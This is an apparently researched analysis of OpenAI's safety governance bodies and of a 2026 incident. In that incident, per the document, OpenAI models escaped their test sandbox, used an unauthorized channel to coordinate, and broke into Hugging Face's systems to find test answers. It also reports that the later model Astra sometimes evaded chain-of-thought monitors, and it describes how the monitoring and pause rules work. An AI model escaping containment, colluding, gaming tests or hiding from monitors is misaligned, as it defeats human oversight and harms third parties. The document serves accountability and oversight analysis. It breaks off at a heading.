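OpenAI starts by running automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the SAG a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that should affect how the SAG interprets them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies, expert testers or outside evaluators.

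If the model has reached the High threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. The SAG can then recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise it can ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

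In the invented cyberattack case, these reports would have preserved more information than the template with a single field for the risk. The two analysts' disagreement about monitoring belongs under limitations, and the SAG could have asked for the two extra weeks of testing. A group that has to be confident could hardly recommend release with a risk estimate of 10 to 40 percent. But OpenAI does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable, so members who thought 10 percent was tolerable and trusted the monitoring could still have recommended release.

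Two other provisions make a recommendation to delay less likely. The SAG "will strive" to recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible when a small fix would do, but in a borderline case it favours adding monitoring over postponing the launch. The group also considers what competitors have already released, since OpenAI's safeguards reduce overall risk less if a similar model is available without them. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for this reason, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the competitor.

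It is less clear who produces the evidence. OpenAI created a preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. In April 2025, a spokesperson said several teams now shared this work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

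### Which models the SAG reviews

The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the final say when it is unclear whether a model needs a review. Such a rule would have helped Mira Murati when she had to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review.

The rule helps only if someone thinks the case is unclear. Small updates to an existing model usually fall outside the framework unless they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, and an executive who is sure that a model is a small update has no reason to ask. On 14 April 2025, the day before it published the second version of the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company said the model did not need a separate report because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. That may well have been correct, but outsiders had no evidence beyond the company's statement.

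### When leadership disagrees

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the SAG's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Bypassing the SAG therefore does not necessarily violate the framework.

One argument for this rule is that without it, advisers could block a decision by not finishing their work, though nobody gave them a veto. Another is that some emergencies need an answer within hours, but the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and leadership can act alone even when there is no emergency.

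Suppose the SAG asks for two more weeks of testing and the chief executive releases the model anyway. Under the framework, OpenAI must document the SAG's decision and reasoning, along with the reports it received. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may limit access to highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning. But the chief executive does not have to answer the SAG's reasons in writing or tell the SSC about the disagreement by any deadline. The SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. The published reasoning might omit the SAG's request for more testing, and outsiders would then be unable to tell that the chief executive had overridden it.

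The framework's first version gave directors stronger rights on paper. OpenAI (2023) promised them a monthly report on risks and appropriate documentation without their "needing to proactively ask". The SAG's chair was to share each case with directors when sending it to leadership, and leadership was to consult them when appointing the SAG's members. The second version contains none of these commitments. OpenAI may have kept some of the practices anyway, but directors who have to ask for information must first know that there is something to ask about, and OpenAI's directors did not know to ask about the Bing test in India.

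The second version also dropped the rule that OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, measured again with the safeguards in place, scored "medium" or below. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and asks the SAG to assess each safeguard separately. This is probably a better way to find out whether the safeguards work, but it depends more on the judgment of the SAG's members, whom leadership chooses.

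### A committee without the chief executive

OpenAI's directors formed the SSC on 28 May 2024. Four of them led it, namely the chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior staff joined them, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes and advise the full board. As a member, Altman was helping to review a system in which he made the final decisions.

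At the end of the review in September, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman was no longer a member, and OpenAI's spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. It had already examined the evaluations of o1, which OpenAI had just released in preview.

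The five staff members left the committee too. This made it more independent, because they all worked for the chief executive, but it also removed the members who knew the evidence best. Of the four remaining directors, Kolter was the only machine learning researcher. OpenAI promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of its safety and security teams but did not say who would choose them, so an evaluator whose manager disagrees with a finding may not get to present it.

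### The agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for 20 commitments. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on these terms, and Delaware issued a parallel statement.

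Both agreements keep the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit and let it require safeguards. It can also halt a release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Without that last provision, executives could answer any objection by pointing out that they had followed the Preparedness Framework. The framework also leaves out many harms. For example, a chatbot that worsens its users' mental health crosses none of the framework's thresholds. Kolter named mental health as one of the committee's concerns in an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

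Kolter also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. However, they appear to go further than the Preparedness Framework, under which the SSC can review a decision but only "the Board" can reverse it. The full board includes Altman, so it matters whether the committee can act without a vote of the other directors.

The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Directors normally have to take shareholders' interests into account, so the rule protects a director who votes for an expensive delay.

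Under the rule, executives can still argue that delaying a release would help a less careful competitor, or that the company needs revenue to pursue its mission, and either could be true. The rule also applies to directors, but the Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive's delegate, who need not be a director, to make the release decision. And the rule covers only "safety and security" matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not publicly defined that phrase.

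When OpenAI signed the agreements, the same coalition, Not For Private Gain, issued its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, was more pessimistic, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

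### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the court transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, that these requests had also delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

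The testimony is at least a partial answer to Weissman, since the committee affected the business by delaying models. The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays. They suggest that the SSC reviews at least some models before release and that the company waits for it to finish, although the Preparedness Framework sets no such deadline. If so, the SSC has considerable power even if it never formally objects, because it can hold up a launch by asking questions.

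Kolter was a witness for OpenAI, though, and had reason to present his committee as effective. He testified under oath but didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The public also doesn't know what the committee was worried about, what the company changed, or how many models the committee reviewed without delaying them. Two delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed five models, but one that rarely objects if it had reviewed fifty. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because executives may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays they will accept. The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers is ambiguous for a similar reason.

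The committee's legal powers are also partly secret. The agreements give it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The coalition asked the company to use the annual mission report that the agreements require to disclose both documents and explain when the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model.

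### Nine directors on two boards

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, which should give it final authority in a dispute. But in early September 2026, nine of its ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If the nonprofit voted on whether to remove that board for ignoring the SSC, those nine would be voting on their own removal.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning. The previous nonprofit board suffered badly from not knowing. Directors' two roles should not conflict on safety matters, because the agreements require them to put the mission first in both. They must also attend annual training on their duties to each board. But directors who have just approved the company's budget and launch plans may still find it hard to judge one of those launches impartially.

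Some directors also have commercial ties. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having business links to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, an SSC member who runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI added two directors in July 2026, and both lead companies that buy its products. Customers have an interest in getting better models soon, though they may also suffer when a model fails.

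The agreements reduce the overlap only slightly. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. At least one other nonprofit director also had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He would meet this requirement if he is not also on the company's board.

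When CalMatters, a news organization, asked OpenAI in 2025 how it would protect the foundation's independence, the company did not respond, Route Fifty reported.

### Part-time overseers and unnamed advisers

The SSC's members all work part-time and oversee a company that releases models often, so they rely on others to read test results and notice what is missing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The following September, he also signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had assigned anyone to oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but the announced jobs were in grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

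The committee may have more help than outsiders can see, because the contract that sets out the company's support is not public. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and Delaware's Department of Justice lists access to the company's employees among the terms. Those employees understand the models better than new hires would, but they depend on the company for their jobs, and the committee would be asking them to help question their own executives. Even two or three analysts who answered only to the committee could compare a briefing with the reports behind it.

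Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to see the nonprofit's role differently at the trial. When lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he said the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This accurately described who does the technical work but left out the nonprofit's job of checking that work through the SSC, which Taylor had chaired in 2024.

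Outsiders know even less about the SAG. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders" but does not name them. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so its independence depends heavily on one person.

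Leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The spokesperson said that this balanced "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". Regular turnover does have that benefit and may keep a group from becoming too comfortable, but it also makes capture by appointment easy. An EPA administrator who wants different advisers has to dismiss the old ones and face press coverage, whereas OpenAI's leadership can wait a few months and let a term expire. Nobody outside the company would notice, because the members' names are secret.

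Staff may not have known much about the process either. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. This is one person's account, and it predates the second version of the framework, which lets employees request the SAG's conclusions. Employees can also report suspected violations through an internal complaints policy.

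### A second framework, for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets new laws such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework. The SAG has a much smaller role in it:

| Task | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
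|---|---|---|
| Describing how a model could cause harm | The SAG reviews and approves the scenarios | OpenAI develops them; no role for the SAG |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold | The SAG decides after reading the test results | OpenAI weighs all the evidence; no body named |
| Judging the safeguards | The SAG assesses them and makes a recommendation | The SAG's recommendations inform OpenAI's justification, "as available and appropriate" |
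| Changing the framework | The SAG reviews changes and advises leadership | The SAG may propose changes, as may several executives; the legal department runs the process |

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. It also notes that the new framework does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level, and says only that the company "may" seek outside advice. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a broader set of risks in some ways. It applies to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would cover a $5 billion cyberattack that falls far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

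OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. The SAG's strongest powers are in that document, which OpenAI can ignore or rewrite more easily than the newer framework that regulators enforce. OpenAI understandably made fewer promises in the newer framework, because the company can be fined for breaking them. The newer framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. Even if a regulator could enforce those details, they include leadership's right to decide without the SAG.

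The SSC, by contrast, has a clearer role in changing the new framework than the old one, because OpenAI must now present material changes to the committee. In 2024 the company said that the SSC would approve its integrated safety framework, but under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which does not mention the committee, the SAG sends proposed changes to leadership.

OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated that version by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that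 its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The rewrite also needs to specify which board can overrule the chief executive, because the current text gives that power to "the Board" and OpenAI has had two boards since October 2025.

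## OpenAI's oversight during the Hugging Face incident and the release of Astra

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have their strongest powers over model releases, but the company's most serious publicly known failure of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Six weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks.

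OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff saw and when. It has said much less about what either safety body did.

### Warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first sign came in late May, when an internal team saw a model using an unauthorized communication channel, along with cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. The report does not name the team or state whom it told.

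A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that models were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". The report gives no reason for this advice. A hacking test tends to produce strange network traffic, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended.

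The activity continued until the service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the models' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July models were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message channel or its significance. On-call staff had identified the channel eight days earlier. At least two groups of employees had therefore seen the behaviour, but apparently neither finding reached the people deciding how to respond. This information gap was well below the level of the SAG or the directors.

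The gap in what leaders knew probably affected the decision to resume. Leaders who saw only a compromised service had good reason to repair it and continue. If they had known that models in separate experiments had been getting around restrictions since May, they would have had reason to doubt that one repair was enough.

OpenAI may have had a further warning. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to chief executive Sam Altman that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's models on an abandoned German website. The researchers' findings suggested that the company knew about the site by June and had cut off access to it, though this is an inference by outsiders. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

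Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, but that only OpenAI's staff had discovered the problem early and then failed to fix it. A second escape was foreseeable by 7 July because the first had just happened, but an attack on another company was harder to predict.

### Learning of the attack from its victim

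Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but connected it to Hugging Face only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, which had ended a week earlier.

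OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after discovering it. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the warnings in May and June. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's researchers revealed in early August that the models had been communicating since May. The company wrote on 26 August that staff had seen some of this at the time. Two months after the May sighting, the people who drafted the first statement may still not have known about it.

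The teams handling the incident reported regularly to executives. OpenAI also said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new restrictions in its research systems and their impact. That statement is the earliest documented link between the incident and the committee.

### Stopping unless staff can show it is safe to continue

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. In the summary, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report says only that they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted a failure by the people involved, which the wording in the technical report leaves open.

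The new rules suggest that the company accepts the stronger version. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. These systems page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule.

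A calculation shows why the starting assumption matters. Suppose that pausing a test does 1 unit of harm and that allowing a real escape to continue does 200. Pausing is then better whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 0.5 percent. Responders who wait until they think an escape is likely will wait far too long, even if they judge the evidence correctly.

OpenAI already had monitoring of this kind before the incident but had not applied it to the tests involved. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In an August update on slowing model development, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. Executives will have a reason to narrow the coverage once attention has moved elsewhere, so the SSC would benefit from regular figures on how much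 work the monitors cover.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Its published outline includes severity levels that trigger a response, but no level at which staff must tell the SAG or the SSC. Without one, part-time directors would still depend on executives to decide which incidents to tell them about.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

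While investigators were still working on the July incident, OpenAI's evaluators found that an upcoming model, Astra, was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

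The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. Separately, after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, of the latest models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

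OpenAI had to improvise these measures because the framework did not say which safeguards a Critical model needed. The company had promised to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that a framework revised in response to a serious incident is not serving its purpose. When OpenAI released Astra, it had still not published the rewrite it announced on 18 August.

In OpenAI's defence, safeguards chosen in April 2025 for abilities that no model yet had might have been wrong, and the company did accept costly delays when the evidence arrived. It could still have settled in advance who must agree before a paused training run restarts, because a framework can specify that without predicting what the model will be able to do.

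The restart shows why that would have helped. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run two days later and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not say who had checked that the run met them.

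### The case for releasing it

In the same announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the framework's standard for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

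OpenAI had evidence in favour of release. In tests with prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did.

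OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on the day of release that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When evaluators instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

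The July lesson is harder to apply because the new rule for pausing dangerous activity depends on monitors noticing it, and OpenAI was releasing a more capable model that could sometimes avoid their notice. The model's better behaviour may more than make up for this, but some of the evidence for it comes from tests that a model might recognize as tests.

OpenAI also expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after release, according to the card's change log. The company explained that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified how the test based on the July incident related to Astra's training. A zero in a table looks more reassuring without those qualifications. If the SAG assessed Astra using the same results, it matters whether its members had the fuller explanation before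 they made a recommendation.

### What is known about the committee's part

OpenAI made several important decisions between June and September. Its public accounts identify the decision-makers in only a few cases:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided, according to OpenAI | Documented role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the cybersecurity test continue | On-call staff advised it | None |
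| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity tests | Not stated | None |
| From 20 July | Stop the tests and restrict research systems | Responders took the first steps | Regular briefings on the restrictions |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | Not stated | None |
| 1–3 September | Judge Astra's safeguards sufficient and release it | Not stated | None |

The committee also had some part in the investigation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a company statement that the review was taking place "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July OpenAI promised to go over the results with both the SSC and the SAG. It wrote in the technical report that the investigation and the repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes". It described the two bodies' general roles but did not say what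 either had asked for or changed in this case.

The public record does not show when the SSC first heard about the models' behaviour, or whether it agreed to the restart of training. Its part in clearing Astra is also unclear, because neither the announcement of 1 September nor the safety overview mentions the committee or the SAG. However, OpenAI used the wording of the standard that the SAG applies, so the group probably made a recommendation. Zico Kolter's testimony in May also suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, so it may have caused part of Astra's delay.

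Blumenthal asked Altman to say by 24 September when the committee learned of the breaches, what role it had in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include similar information in its annual mission report.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, conducted an outside investigation of the models' behaviour, but it did not cover these questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Redwood Research (2026), which published the same report, says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had provided data for only one week.

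On either account, the period excludes the sighting in late May and the days in July before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. The investigators could describe what the models did but not how warnings moved through the company, and outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of that.

### Changes on both sides of the boundary

The incident coincided with changes among the staff who supply the SAG with evidence. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure around 10 July, days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team that month, though the company disputes that it disbanded the team.

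The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, since several groups already shared the work of assessing catastrophic risks. Spreading the work can bring in more expertise, and specialists in cyberattacks and biology can work in separate groups. But when no single group is responsible for the whole assessment, the SAG has more difficulty knowing whom to ask about a missing result. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made one group responsible for the whole assessment of Astra.

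Paul Christiano joined the SSC six days after the release of Astra, on the same day as Blumenthal's letter, so he took no part as a director in clearing the model. The committee then had at least two members, Christiano and Kolter, who could question a technical briefing in detail.

Christiano has also worked on AI safety for the US government, and OpenAI had said in August that it would involve government agencies in testing Astra. Experience with government testing is useful on the SSC. But anyone who served on the SSC while working for an organization that assesses OpenAI's products would have a conflict of interest, and would need to recuse themselves from decisions on one side.

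### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

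OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies. It added that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

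The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that a technique used in Astra might make models harder to monitor. They said they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their attempts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

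Each also responded to the reasons they had heard. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He responded that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had objected to her access to an executive's email. She said the executive had granted it for recruiting work, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

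The two accounts conflict on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI referred to "clear policies", whereas the letter says policies for the unprecedented investigation were still "being developed in real time". Both could be partly true, since a company may have clear general rules about confidential information but no settled rule about what an employee may tell an investigator it has invited in. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR in its comments to Fortune, but Korbak says this was the only reason he was given.

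By 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations. It may have had good reasons, since a detailed explanation could expose private personnel matters or repeat the information it wanted to protect. Confidentiality rules are also necessary in this kind of work, because a careless message could help an attacker exploit an unfixed flaw. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the cautious ones may stop talking to outsiders.

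### How staff reach the boards

The letter is a rare public example of technical staff writing directly to the bodies that oversee an AI developer. They sent it only after losing their jobs, though some of them had access before then. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his monitoring work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. But this informal support did not protect him when the company decided it no longer trusted him.

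The authors also introduced themselves "for those of you who do not know us", so they evidently expected that some members of OpenAI's oversight bodies would not recognize the people who had helped investigate the company's most serious incident. If the SSC had interviewed the investigators itself, it would have known at least two of them.

Protecting employees who speak up would not have prevented the failure in the summer. As far as the public record shows, nobody silenced the team that saw the unauthorized activity in May or the responders who saw it in June. They either did not realize how much it mattered or told people who did not pass it on. Automatic reporting can help in such cases because it does not depend on someone deciding that a finding is important enough to escalate.

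After the dismissals, even employees who recognize a danger may be afraid to discuss it. Automatic reports help less with this problem, because an employee's most valuable contribution is often a doubt that no sensor records. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling the SSC before it dismisses anyone who has given evidence to a safety investigation, and by letting the committee hear from that person. The company could still enforce its rules, but it would first have to explain the case to someone outside management.

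### Outside assessors inside the company

The three researchers' first recommendation was that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared the company might use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

In November the company signed agreements with four organizations whose staff would work on its premises: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the programme on 16 November. The inclusion of METR counts against the researchers' worst fear. Their fear about narrower access was better founded, because each of the two arrangements with published details covers a defined subject for a limited time:

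- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The work covers training, testing and internal use, under what it calls "scoped rules of access".
- Transluce has a six-week pilot, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff are reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

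NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they lacked the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from the pledge.

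A restricted pilot is easier to finish in six weeks, and a company that has just suffered a security breach has reason to limit how many people can see its most sensitive systems. But assessors with a fixed subject are less likely to discover something that nobody thought to ask about. In May, the important evidence was one team's odd observation, which an assessor studying OpenAI's standard tests might never have heard about.

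OpenAI's protocols for the assessors cover the scope of their work, a secure place to do it, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, the timing of publication, and oversight and dispute resolution. Disputes are most likely when an assessor asks for records outside the agreed scope, or when OpenAI wants to remove something from a report. A rule for settling them adds little independence if the managers whose work is being assessed make the final decision. The SSC would be a more suitable judge because it has formal authority over safety matters and would learn about the disagreement in the process.

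OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, whether or not Apollo wins a dispute. If OpenAI refuses to provide some records, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions do not cover them, much as governments at the IPCC can record their reservations when they accept a report.

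## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whereas OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) oversee the chief executive and the RSO. The trustees can appoint a majority of the directors but, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they have no general power to halt a release.

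Most of these roles come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research.

### How a Risk Report moves through the company

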